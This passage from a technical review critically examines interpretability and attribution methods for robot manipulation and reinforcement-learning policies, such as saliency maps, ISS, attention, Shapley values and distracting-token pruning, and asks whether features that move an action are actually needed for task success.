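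The high saliency therefore pointed to something that affected the agent's behaviour, but it gave little indication of how much. Atrey and colleagues correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency at each time step. For object saliency, which is measured by covering a whole object with the background colour, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. At the highest of these, one change accounts for about 7.5 percent of the variance in the other. Gradient maps gave correlations of 0.26 to 0.29, and blurring gave slightly negative ones.

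The main text describes the object-saliency correlations as significant for only one of the four alterations, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three. These p-values are what 1,000 independent measurements would give. Successive steps of a game are not independent, however, so it is unclear whether the correlations are significant.

#### Distance to the enemies

While watching an agent play Amidar, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies. They checked the impression in 1,000 recorded frames and then intervened by moving the enemies.

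The paper reports no correlation between saliency and distance, but its appendix shows some for the blurring method. In the recorded frames, all five enemies were more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the experimenters set the distance themselves, the correlation was significant for only one enemy, at −0.13. Something else that varied with distance during normal play, such as the enemy's place in the maze, may have produced much of the original correlation. However, the samples for the other four enemies were smaller, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

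As in Breakout, the experiment measured saliency, not behaviour, so it does not show whether the agent avoided nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues tested one agent in each of two games, and they describe the choice of model as arbitrary because they were studying the method of explanation. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses that experiments can then test.

### Testing whether ISS follows the action

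Zhang and colleagues compute their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) by blurring random parts of the image and recording the change in the action. They tested it against two simpler scores, attention in the vision encoder and token norm, which is the length of the vector that the encoder produces for each image patch. In 1,000 episodes from AGNOSTOS, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they altered only "nuisance regions" such as walls, reflections and distractors. They added texture, warped the regions, or blurred parts of them.

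For each episode, Zhang and colleagues measured how much π0.5's action changed and how similar the saliency maps were before and after each alteration. They expect a faithful map to change more when the action changes more. These are the correlations between the two changes, in the order they list them. They do not state in the text which value belongs to which alteration.

| Score | First value | Second value | Third value |
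|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

With 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error of each correlation is below 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead of ISS.

The test somewhat favours ISS because ISS is an average of squared changes in the action, which the test also measures. The other two scores come from the vision encoder, which runs before the model uses the instruction or the action expert. If a change in the encoder doesn't affect later layers, the attention map changes while the action stays the same, and the correlation falls. Attention from the action tokens, gradients or plain occlusion would have been stronger baselines.

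The overlap is greatest for the blurred patches, which Zhang and colleagues generate with the same kind of random grid and the same blurring as ISS. Huber and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their Atari study. A common test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and checks how quickly the output changes. Huber and colleagues thought this test was too similar to the way their maps were made, so they instead started from a fully altered image and uncovered the highest-scoring pixels first.

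Still, the overlap cannot explain all of ISS's lead, because ISS also had the highest correlation for texture and warping, which are not part of its calculation. Cosine similarity, the measure used, ignores the overall size of the scores, so ISS gains no advantage merely because all its values grow when the action becomes more sensitive.

A more serious limitation is that the test does not check whether the map highlights the right regions. Flipping every ISS map from left to right would make the maps highlight the wrong regions, but it would not change the similarity between any two of them or any of the three correlations. A more direct test would alter one region at a time and compare the change in the action with the region's original score.

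Zhang and colleagues also tested robustness, which is whether a map stays the same when the action does. They selected 200 episodes in which noise barely changed the action, and added noise to the nuisance regions. The similarity between the maps before and after the noise was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token norm.

The value for ISS is less impressive than it looks, because ISS gives positive scores even to regions that the policy ignores. In the earlier example of 49 grid cells, the cell that matters scores 1 and the rest score 0.5. Two such maps with a different cell at 1 still have a cosine similarity of 12.75 / 13 = 0.98. Subtracting 0.5 from every cell would reduce their similarity to 0.

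In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) found that a different kind of score did better. They replaced camera images, joint readings or instructions during parts of a rollout and scored each input by its effect on final success. On 30 LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, these scores identified what the task required better than scores based on the change in a single action. The test used to compare the scores also measured success. Together, the two studies suggest choosing a score to match the claim, because a score based on changes in the action may be good evidence about the action but a poor guide to what the task requires.

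### Masked images unlike any in training

When hiding an object changes the action, the cause may be that the object is missing or that the edited image looks unfamiliar. A policy trained on ordinary camera images has had no examples of black polygons or large blurred squares, so its training doesn't determine how it should respond to them. Kim and Canny blacked out the pixels in each blob. ISS hides many grid cells at once, so even the unhidden parts of the image appear in an unfamiliar setting. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of ISS replaces a token with the average token from the training data to limit this problem, but the procedure they ran blurs the pixels instead.

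A feature's score can be too high or too low. If a policy slows the arm down whenever the image looks unfamiliar, covering a large area of blank wall will change the action, and the wall will receive a high score. Blurring a red cup leaves a red smudge in the same place, so a policy that finds the cup by its colour may act just as before. The cup then receives a low score, even though removing it would change the action completely.

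One precaution is to repeat the test with different replacements. Huber and colleagues used both black and random pixels because earlier work had found that the choice strongly affects the result. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so painting an object black is similar to deleting it, but a kitchen or workbench has no single background colour. Kim and Park used an average image for their main results and checked them with plain grey, blur and noise. If a feature scores highly with every replacement, the score is less likely to be due to one of them, but all four can produce unnatural images. Changing the scene and taking a new picture avoids this problem. Atrey and colleagues did this by changing the game.

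### Patches that hold information about the rest of the image

Attention maps have a different problem, even when the image is unedited. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large vision transformers produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors. A classifier given one of these tokens identified the content of the whole image much more accurately than one given an ordinary token, but the long-vector tokens had lost information about their own patches. The proposed explanation is that the network reuses tokens from patches that add little to their surroundings to store other information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long-vector tokens to a small set of neurons and described how these tokens make attention maps noisy.

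When a token stores information about another part of the image, a policy may use the token without using the image region at the token's position. An attention map tends to blur this distinction. For example, if a token at an empty corner of the table held information about the cup, deleting the token could change the action, while repainting that corner might not. The deletion would show that the policy uses the token, but repainting is needed to test whether the policy uses the corner's appearance.

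Token norm is especially prone to this problem because it gives the highest scores to the tokens with the longest vectors. In one example of a robot closing a jar, Zhang and colleagues calculated that 76 percent of what token norm ranked highest in the front camera's view lay in nuisance regions. Storage tokens in the background could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues did not check.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes a suitable check. It separates the 2 percent of tokens with the longest vectors from the rest, trains a classifier to predict each token's original position in the image, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. If the classifier did much worse on the long-vector tokens of a robot policy's encoder, their positions on a heatmap would be a poor guide to which objects the policy uses. Researchers can also give the network extra tokens,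 called registers. The 2025 study adds them without retraining the model, so researchers could test whether attention on an empty piece of table disappears once the network can store information in the registers instead.

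## Why can a task succeed without a feature that changes the action?

Suppose an experimenter removes the toy from the table, takes a new picture, and finds that the policy's action changes. The toy's high attribution score then correctly indicated that the toy affects the action. The cup may still reach the plate just as often, because later actions correct the error, the task tolerates it, another feature supplies the same information, or the action changed in a phase where it makes no difference.

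### Feedback corrects errors

The toy policy from the discussion of gradients shows how this works when it runs for a whole rollout. Its command is u = 0.5e + 0.1d, where e is the distance left to the target and d is the distractor's position, which stays at 4. Let the distances be in centimetres, and let the arm move by u towards the target before the policy receives its next image. The new distance is then:

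e′ = e − u = 0.5e − 0.4

If the arm starts 10 cm from the target, its distance after each of the next five steps is 4.6, 1.9, 0.55, −0.13 and −0.46 cm, where a negative number means that the arm has passed the target. The arm comes to rest 0.8 cm past the target, where the command is zero (e = −0.8). Without the distractor, its term is zero, so the distance halves at every step and the arm settles on the target.

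The distractor adds 0.4 cm to every command. If the arm planned all its movements from the first image, these additions would total 8 cm after 20 steps. With feedback, the error never exceeds 0.8 cm because the target term pulls the arm back once it has gone too far. The final error is the distractor's contribution divided by the weight on the distance, 0.4 / 0.5, so the same distractor causes less error in a policy that responds more strongly to the target. A distractor that appears in only one image shifts the arm by 0.4 cm, and about 0.01 cm of that shift remains five steps later.

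Feedback can also make errors grow. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that has learned to predict its next action from its previous one. If it brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking. The paper compares two limits on how much performance an imitation policy can lose over T steps. If the policy errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator met, the loss can reach T²ε. If it errs at that rate in the situations it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most c to the loss, the limit is cTε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and c = 1, the limits are 10 and 0.1. A small change in the action can therefore affect performance much more, or much less, than its size suggests.

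### Tasks tolerate small errors

An error of 0.8 cm may or may not matter, depending on the task. Let a rollout last 20 steps and succeed if the arm ends within a set tolerance of the target:

| Terms in the command | Where the arm ends | Tolerance of 1 cm | Tolerance of 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and distractor | 0.8 cm past the target | Success | Failure |
| Target only | On the target | Success | Success |
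| Distractor only | 2 cm short, still moving | Failure | Failure |

At a tolerance of 1 cm, the policy succeeds with and without the distractor, so the distractor's necessity gap is zero. At 0.5 cm, the policy succeeds only without the distractor, so the gap is −100 percentage points. Removing the target term leaves a constant command of 0.4, so the arm drifts forward at the same speed wherever the target is. With more time, it would pass over the target and continue.

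The target's gap is 1 at the wider tolerance. At the narrower tolerance it is zero, because the policy fails with or without the target term. A gap of zero is therefore evidence against need only if the policy succeeds reasonably often when no term is removed.

The gap also depends on the rule for success. On its fourth step the arm comes within 0.13 cm of the target, so it would succeed at either tolerance if the task only required touching a button once. Varying the scene changes the gap as well. The arm stops 0.2d past the target, so if the distractor's position d is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, the arm ends within 0.5 cm in 62.5 percent of rollouts, and the gap is −37.5 points. The gradient for the distractor is 0.1 in all of these cases.

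Some tasks can be completed with entirely different actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent at a junction where the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines its action even though it would do just as well without the sign.

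### Features duplicate one another

Suppose there is no distractor and two cameras each show the distance to the target, so that the policy becomes:

u = 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂

If the experimenter unplugs one camera, its term becomes zero and the command halves. From 10 cm away, the arm then takes 11 steps instead of 5 to come within 0.5 cm of the target. With a limit of 20 steps it succeeds either way, so each camera has a gap of zero. If the experimenter unplugs both, the arm doesn't move, and the gap for the pair is 1. The policy needs at least one camera, but an experimenter who tested each separately could wrongly conclude that it needs neither. Removing features in groups avoids this mistake. The result also depends on the step limit. With a limit of 8 steps, the arm would end 1 cm short of the target using one camera, so the policy would need both.

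Kim and Park found signs of similar duplication when they replaced inputs in different phases of a robot's task. They examined 1,046 pairs of an earlier and a later input that seemed redundant. Keeping the later input raised success by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the earlier input was intact, and by 8.2 points when it was replaced. Kim and Park had selected the pairs for showing this pattern, which explains part of the difference. They got better evidence by retesting 38 of the pairs under new combinations of inputs. In those tests, the later input added 6.6 points more when the earlier one was replaced than when it was intact, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 10.6.

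### A feature may matter only in one phase

If the toy policy's distractor is visible only during the first 10 of the 20 steps, the arm corrects nearly all of the error and ends less than 0.001 cm past the target. If the distractor is visible only during the last three steps, the arm ends 0.7 cm past. In both cases the distractor adds 0.4 cm to each command it affects, but with a tolerance of 0.5 cm, the task fails only when the distractor appears late.

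Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, used a simulated assembly task to test whether it matters when one policy's actions replace another's. One policy received only camera images, and the other also received proprioception (the gripper's position, orientation and opening). The vision-only policy controlled the arm except for ten steps, when the arm followed the actions that the other policy chose from the same observations. The swap had little effect while the arm was moving steadily forward, but noticeably lowered success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together.

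The swap shows that a policy's errors can matter at some moments and not at others, but it replaced the whole policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. The two policies may also have disagreed more during the difficult moments, which would make the swap a larger intervention there.

In 25 of Kim and Park's 30 tasks, the input that contributed most to success changed between phases. In LIBERO's Goal group, the instruction contributed prominently at the start, while the wrist camera and joint readings became more important later. Averaging a score over the rollout hides such changes. A feature needed only at the moment of grasping can have a low average, while a region with high attribution during a long approach may have no effect on the result.

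### A needed feature can have a gradient of zero

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose that the toy policy has no distractor and that the robot limits its speed to 1 cm per step:

u = min(1, 0.5e)

When the arm starts 10 cm from the target, the command stays at its limit for the first eight steps. A slight change in the distance would not change the command, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. But if the experimenter removed the target term, the command would be zero and the arm would never leave its starting position. The target therefore has a necessity gap of 1, even though its score is zero in each of those eight frames.

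Changing the distance can reveal the dependence only if the change is large enough. Replacing a distance of 10 with 0 stops the arm, but replacing it with 5 leaves the command at 1. An occlusion test that makes the target look closer could therefore miss the dependence, just as the gradient does.

### Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give a feature separate scores for its influence on what an agent does, on how well it does, and on how well somebody expects it to do. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are features. A characteristic function v(C) gives the result when only the features in the set C are known, and the score of feature i is its average contribution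 over every order in which the n features could become known:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. The framework defines three characteristic functions for a state s and an action a:

- Behaviour: the average probability of a over the states that the agent visits and that match s in the features in C.
- Outcome: the expected return, or total reward, from s if the agent acts on that average in s and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
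- Prediction: the average estimate of the return over the visited states that match s in the features in C.

One of their examples is a car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the sign shows right and 10 miles, and the car turns right, although the left turn is just as short. At the second junction the sign shows left and 2 miles. Turning left there reaches the destination, while turning right takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Every action costs 1 point and arrival earns 10. These are the scores of the arrow for the turn that the car takes:

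| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The distance has the same scores as the arrow because either one alone identifies the junction. Without either, the agent chooses each turn with probability 0.5. Learning the arrow raises the probability of the correct turn by 0.5 if the distance is unknown and by 0 if it is known, so the arrow's behaviour score is the average, 0.25. At the first junction, the return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so both features have an outcome score of zero. At the second, the expected return is 4 with a random turn and 9 with the correct one, so each feature's outcome score is half the difference, 2.5.

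The prediction scores come from the returns at the two junctions, 8 and 9, which average 8.5. Knowing the car is at the first junction lowers the estimate by 0.5, so each feature scores −0.25 even though it has no effect on the return. By contrast, an agent that plays Tic-Tac-Toe perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so no square helps predict the result and all prediction scores are zero. The squares the opponent has marked still have high outcome scores, because the agent must see them to block a winning row.

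The arrow has the same influence on behaviour at both junctions, but it affects the return at only one. The framework makes this difference between action sensitivity and need explicit. Still, a positive outcome score does not prove need. At the second junction, hiding only the arrow leaves the return at 9, because the car can use the distance. Likewise, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, each of the two cameras has a necessity gap of zero but a Shapley value of 0.5 for success, because the Shapley value also counts situations in which the other camera is off.

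The outcome score hides features only in the state being explained, and the agent sees everything in all other states. A robot's camera image almost never repeats exactly, so on a robot the score measures the effect of hiding a feature for a single frame. In the toy policy, feedback would erase the effect of hiding the distractor in one early frame, even though the distractor's influence over the whole rollout makes the policy miss at the narrow tolerance.

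The framework also treats a missing feature as unknown rather than absent. If the distractor is at position 4 in every state the policy visits, hiding its position leaves the average action the same, so its score is zero. Removing the distractor from the table would still change where the arm stops.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features, as close to the limit of exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train networks to estimate the values instead, which reduces the computation but doesn't change what the scores mean.

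### Scoring the whole rollout

Kim and Park avoid the single-frame problem by replacing an input for an entire phase. They record one successful rollout and divide it into three to six phases at points where the robot's motion changes. A block is one of four inputs (two cameras, joint readings and the instruction) during one phase, so each task has 12 to 24 blocks. They replace the blocks in various combinations and run the robot from the same starting state each time, taking new camera images as the scene changes. Each block's score is its estimated Shapley value for final success.

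Testing every combination of 24 blocks would take about 16.8 million rollouts. Kim and Park instead sample 128 random orders and add the blocks one at a time, which takes at most 3,200 rollouts per task for one kind of replacement.

To check the scores, they replaced the one to five highest-scoring blocks and measured the loss of success. They summarised this as an area under a curve, where a higher number means that the method found more important blocks:

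| Method for ranking the blocks | Loss after replacing the top blocks | Success with only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Replacing one block at a time measures the necessity gap of that block, and on the first test it was not clearly worse than the Shapley values. Much of the Shapley values' advantage on that test over scores based on the immediate action may therefore come from measuring success over a full rollout, which both methods do. The second test favours Shapley values more clearly, but under every method the policy rarely succeeds on five blocks or fewer, so the ranking does not identify a small set of inputs that is sufficient for the task.

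The rollouts also show that the robot can compensate for lost information without returning to its original path. In 62.5 percent of the redundant cases that Kim and Park examined, a later input helped offset the drop in success from losing an earlier one, but did not bring the gripper back towards the original path. Among control pairs with almost no interaction, the gripper moved back towards that path in half the cases, but the later input offset the drop in success in only 18.8 percent. Distance from the original path is therefore a poor substitute for measuring success.

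This method brings attribution closer to measuring need, because its scores include the effects of feedback, tolerance and timing. But it can only score everything one camera shows during a whole phase, so it can show that the wrist camera contributes to a grasp but cannot separate the toy's contribution from the plate's. The results also come from a single policy in simulation and depend on the one successful rollout that defines each task's phases.

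### Cues that work until conditions change

A policy can also depend on a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but fails when the policy acts on its own. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light predicts braking very well, so a network can learn to brake only when the light is on. When that network drives the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it brakes. The paper calls this error causal misidentification, but most later work calls it causal confusion.

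A high attribution score for this light would be correct, because switching it on would make the network brake. Yet the light's necessity gap is zero in situations that require braking, since the network fails to brake whether the light is visible or covered. In the example, a second network trained without seeing the dashboard learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well. Testing the trained network shows whether it needs the light, but finding out whether a network can learn the task without the light requires retraining.

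De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in several control tasks and Atari games. In the games, a number on the screen showed the last action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in new recordings almost perfectly, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the networks that could see the previous action played worse than the others, even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

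Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many such failures occur because a network can often infer the previous action from earlier images and repeat it. For example, a driver at a red light brakes for many steps and then accelerates. A network that always repeats the last action predicts all but one of these actions correctly, but its car never starts moving. In six simulated control tasks, they measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The imitation policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six. In the one-legged hopping robot task, the prediction error for the imitation policy was about one eighth of that for the expert.

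Researchers disagree about the cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that these experiments contain no hidden confounder, because the network can observe every relevant variable. They think ordinary imitation would learn the correct rule from unlimited data covering every situation, but that the network fails because it has limited data or capacity, and because feedback takes it into situations that the demonstrations do not cover. They agree that a hidden confounder would be a different problem, which more data of the same kind could not solve.

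*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example of that problem with only one decision, so errors cannot build up. Under the original conditions, two policies with a hidden confounder score 0.721 and 0.688, compared with 0.750 for the expert. These differences are about as large as evaluation noise, but the policies' rule becomes wrong once the hidden factor changes. The two explanations call for different remedies, but both imply that good results on the demonstrations do not show that a cue will keep working.

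Robot arms had a similar problem in Lu and colleagues' eight simulated tasks, where policies that combined images and proprioception in the simplest way succeeded about 10 percentage points less often, on average, than policies with images alone. With objects placed outside the range of training positions, success at picking items from a bin fell from 63 to 59 percent for the vision-only policy and from 49 to 32 percent for the combined one. Lu and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the gripper's state predicts the demonstrated action so easily that the network learns less from the images, although only the images show where the object is.

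The gripper's state was still useful. Weakening its influence on learning during changes of motion made the combined policy do better than the vision-only policy on all eight tasks. The combined policy's earlier weaker performance therefore came from how the network had learned to use the gripper's state, and doesn't show that the tasks are better done without it.

Policies can also rely too little on the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that recent diffusion policies often miss important links between past and future actions. Its remedy is to train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) retested this remedy with a slightly different implementation and got mixed results. Much of the benefit seemed to come from keeping the image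 encoder fixed, which was also part of the original training procedure.

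## Do policies succeed while giving weight to distractors?

With a tolerance of 1 cm, the toy policy succeeded even though the distractor shifted every command. To find out whether real policies do the same, an experimenter has to measure both how much weight a policy gives to things the task does not require and whether it succeeds in those same attempts. Li and colleagues came close to doing this with Distracting Token Pruning (DTP), a method that hides the parts of the image that seem to distract a VLA.

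### How DTP chooses which tokens to hide

DTP works while the robot is running and requires no retraining. It identifies distracting tokens from the model's own attention, without a person marking the objects that matter:

1. Measure the attention that each image token receives from the words of the instruction, averaged over the words and a few chosen layers.
2. Lower the scores in the corners of the image, smooth the result, and keep the k highest-scoring tokens as the "important region".
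3. For the action token that the model is generating, add up its attention to each image token over all layers, with more weight on layers that attend more to the image.
4. Find the highest attention value inside the important region, aₘ. Mark every token outside the region whose attention exceeds τ × aₘ.
5. Hide the marked tokens and generate the action again.

Li and colleagues tested three models and set k and τ separately for each. SpatialVLA keeps 109 of its 256 image tokens in the important region, with τ = 0.5, so a token outside the region can count as distracting if it gets just over half the attention of the top token inside. Nora keeps 40 of 64 tokens, with τ = 1.22, and hides at most two. UniVLA keeps 512 of 1,024, with τ = 0.7. Its instruction comes before the image, so the words cannot attend to the image. DTP therefore compares the embeddings of the words and image tokens instead.

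A token counts as "important" here if it is linked to the words of the instruction. An instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel" does not mention the gripper, so the gripper may fall outside the important region. Step 2 also assumes that whatever matters is away from the corners. That assumption had a large effect on SpatialVLA. When Li and colleagues left out the corner and smoothing adjustments, all eight of SpatialVLA's grasp and success rates on one set of tasks were identical to those of the unmodified model.

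### Did pruning raise the success rate?

The main test used four simulated tasks for the WidowX robot arm: putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green block on a yellow one, and an eggplant in a basket. Li and colleagues do not state the number of trials, but every success rate is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task, or 96 per model. The counts and intervals below are based on that assumption.

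| Model | Without pruning | With pruning | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 28 of 96 (29.2%) | 36 of 96 (37.5%) | +8.3 | −5 to 22 |
| Nora | 6 of 96 (6.2%) | 11 of 96 (11.5%) | +5.2 | −3 to 13 |
| UniVLA | 66 of 96 (68.7%) | 71 of 96 (74.0%) | +5.2 | −8 to 18 |

None of the three gains is clearly larger than chance could produce. If pruning had no effect, about 30 percent of such experiments would still show a difference at least as large as SpatialVLA's or Nora's, and about half would show one at least as large as UniVLA's. The average gain over the three models is 6.3 points with a standard error of 3.4, which is suggestive but could still be due to chance. Comparing the same starting scenes with and without pruning might be more sensitive, but would require the outcome of each trial.

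Other results make it more likely that the improvement is real. Li and colleagues also tested two of the models on Google robot tasks and one on the four groups of LIBERO, and average success rose in all eight comparisons. The largest gain on LIBERO was Nora's, from 69.6 to 76.2 percent on the Long group. If each group had 500 trials, which fits the reported rates, this gain is about 2.4 standard errors.

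However, Li and colleagues chose the layers, region size and threshold for each model by experiment, and they don't mention using separate tasks for this. If they used the test tasks, the reported gains are somewhat too high. The problem is worse in a further analysis, where they tried many values of τ on each WidowX task and reported the best result as approaching the model's upper limit. Even if τ had no effect and the policy succeeded in a quarter of attempts, the best of ten independent sets of 24 trials would have about nine successes instead of six.

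### Why pruning without loss is evidence against need

The estimated necessity gaps for the tokens that DTP hides are −8.3, −5.2 and −5.2 points. The WidowX results don't show a gap clearly below zero, so they don't establish that these tokens harm the policy. To show that the policy doesn't need the tokens, it is enough to rule out a gap above some margin.

Averaged over the three models, the 95 percent interval for the effect of hiding the tokens extends only to a drop in success of about half a point. The models' separate results are less conclusive. UniVLA could have lost up to 8 points, and Nora succeeded so rarely that its success could fall by only 6. But on average, these policies gave high attention to tokens they could do without, so high attention to tokens does not show that a policy needs them.

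This conclusion applies to the hidden tokens but may not apply to the objects at their positions. The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the tokens are hidden, so other tokens may still carry information about a toy whose own tokens are hidden. DTP also chooses a new set of tokens as the scene changes, so the results do not show that the policy can do without any particular object for a whole rollout.

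The low-attention parts of the image matter too. As a control, Li and colleagues hid random tokens from outside the important region. SpatialVLA then succeeded in 17 of 96 WidowX trials, compared with 36 when DTP chose the tokens. This difference is too large to be chance, so success depends on which tokens are hidden. On the Google robot's tasks, random hiding lowered Nora's success from 48.7 to 32.0 percent in one set of scenes and from 50.4 to 26.8 percent in another. The region labelled unimportant therefore seems to contain information that Nora needs. However, it is unclear how many tokens the random version hid, and hiding more of them could explain part of the drop.

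### Attention in failed and successful episodes

Li and colleagues also ran the three models without pruning and added up the attention on all tokens outside the important region. For every model, failed episodes had more of this attention than successful ones (p < 0.001). The difference was clearest in the middle of the episode, when the robot begins to grasp and move the object. Li and colleagues conclude that attention to irrelevant regions is a key source of failure.

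The p-value does not measure the size of the difference. With 500 successful and 500 failed episodes, a test would give p < 0.001 even if a randomly chosen failure had more irrelevant attention than a randomly chosen success only 57 percent of the time. The two groups would overlap almost completely, so many successes would have more irrelevant attention than many failures.

The question of need depends on how much attention remains outside the important region in successful episodes. Li and colleagues show this amount only in a plot and give no averages. It cannot be zero, because the softmax gives every token some attention. A useful comparison would be a policy that spreads its attention evenly over the image, which would put 57 percent outside the important region for SpatialVLA, 37.5 percent for Nora and 50 percent for UniVLA.

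In the pruned runs, DTP hides at most two of the 24 tokens outside Nora's important region, so at least 22 remain in every successful episode. The threshold lets a remaining token receive up to 1.22 times as much attention as any token inside the important region. Successful episodes can therefore include heavy attention on regions labelled unimportant, although the published figures do not show how often this happens.

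Failure may also cause attention to spread. If the gripper misses the carrot, the next images show an unusual scene, and attention may spread in response. Failed episodes also tend to last until the time limit. Li and colleagues rescaled all episodes to the same length, so the middle of a failed episode may show an arm that has been stuck for some time, while the middle of a successful one shows a grasp. Comparing attention just before the first error would help show whether the spread of attention leads to failure or results from it.

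### Heatmaps drawn only from failures

Li and colleagues compared failures with successes, but Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, present heatmaps only from failures. They used Grad-CAM on OpenVLA's failed attempts at nine simulated tasks. In one task, the instruction is to move a blue plastic bottle near a sponge, but the heatmap highlights a Coke can, which the model often saw in training. From these maps they conclude that the policy tends to base its actions on irrelevant features, and that this is a major cause of poor generalisation.

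Heatmaps from failures alone cannot show that a bright distractor is a warning sign. Suppose the can is bright in 80 percent of failed attempts. If it is also bright in 80 percent of successful ones, its brightness does not help predict failure. If it is bright in only 20 percent of successes, it is a warning sign. The heatmaps from failures would look the same in both cases.

OpenVLA succeeded at moving one object near another in 58.7 percent of 300 trials, or about 176 attempts, but the collection includes none of these successes. On three of the other tasks the model never succeeded, so there were no successful attempts to compare.

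Wu and colleagues' remedy does not depend on the heatmaps. At each step, they paint the target objects out of the image and compare the policy's action probabilities with and without them:

π*(a) ∝ π(a | image) × [π(a | image) / π(a | image without targets)]^α

This favours actions that become more likely when the target is visible. Suppose the policy reaches for the bottle with probability 0.4 and the can with probability 0.6, and painting out the bottle changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the new weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the bottle and 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 for the can, so the robot reaches for the bottle with probability 0.8.

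Over nine tasks with 300 trials each, this method raised OpenVLA's average success from 16.8 to 25.3 percent, and π0's, the predecessor of π0.5, from 63.9 to 69.6 percent. Both gains are much larger than chance would explain, and they support the idea that these policies often give the target too little influence. They do not confirm the heatmap of the can, because success on that task rose only from 58.7 percent to between 59.0 and 64.0 percent, depending on how the researchers marked the targets. Each of these rates has a margin of error of more than 5 points.

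Wu and colleagues changed the scene and found more direct evidence that irrelevant properties affect success. When they altered the brightness, success fell by 48 percent for OpenVLA in simulation and by 75 percent for π0 on a real robot. The policies evidently need familiar lighting, or something that changes with it, even though a person could do these tasks in dimmer light.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

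Zhang and colleagues studied the relation between irrelevant influence and success across many tasks. They scored each image with ISS, their random-blurring method, and divided it into the robot, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and nuisance regions such as walls. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring tokens that lie in nuisance regions:

NMR@k = average of |Hₖ ∩ nuisance| / |Hₖ|

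The main text defines Hₖ as the set of top-scoring tokens that together hold k percent of the total score. The appendix describes two other calculations, one based on the highest-scoring pixels and one on the share of the total score that lies in nuisance regions. These can give quite different numbers.

The printed ISS estimator gives positive scores to ignored regions, which is a problem for all three. In the earlier example with 49 grid cells, the one cell that matters scores 1 and the other 48 score 0.5 each, for a total of 25. Ten percent of that is 2.5, so the top 10 percent consists of the cell that matters and three ignored cells. If 30 of the 48 ignored cells are background and ties break at random, the expected NMR@10 is 47 percent, even though the policy ignores the background completely. With only 10 background cells, it would be 16 percent, so the ratio depends partly on how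 much of the image is background.

#### The correlation with success

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on these and 23 new ones. They ran 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds, 5,125 in total, which gave 205 pairs of NMR and success rate. With k = 10, the correlation between NMR and success rate was −0.77, so tasks with a higher NMR tended to have lower success rates. They take this as evidence that NMR predicts how well a policy generalises.

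They chose k = 10 because it gave the strongest correlation of the five cutoffs they tried. This probably made little difference, since they also report a negative correlation at the other four and describe the weakening at the extremes as slight. It matters more that the 205 pairs are not independent. On 13 of the 18 training tasks, all five seeds had the same success rate. Treating the data as 41 independent tasks gives a 95 percent interval of −0.87 to −0.61 for the correlation, which is still strong.

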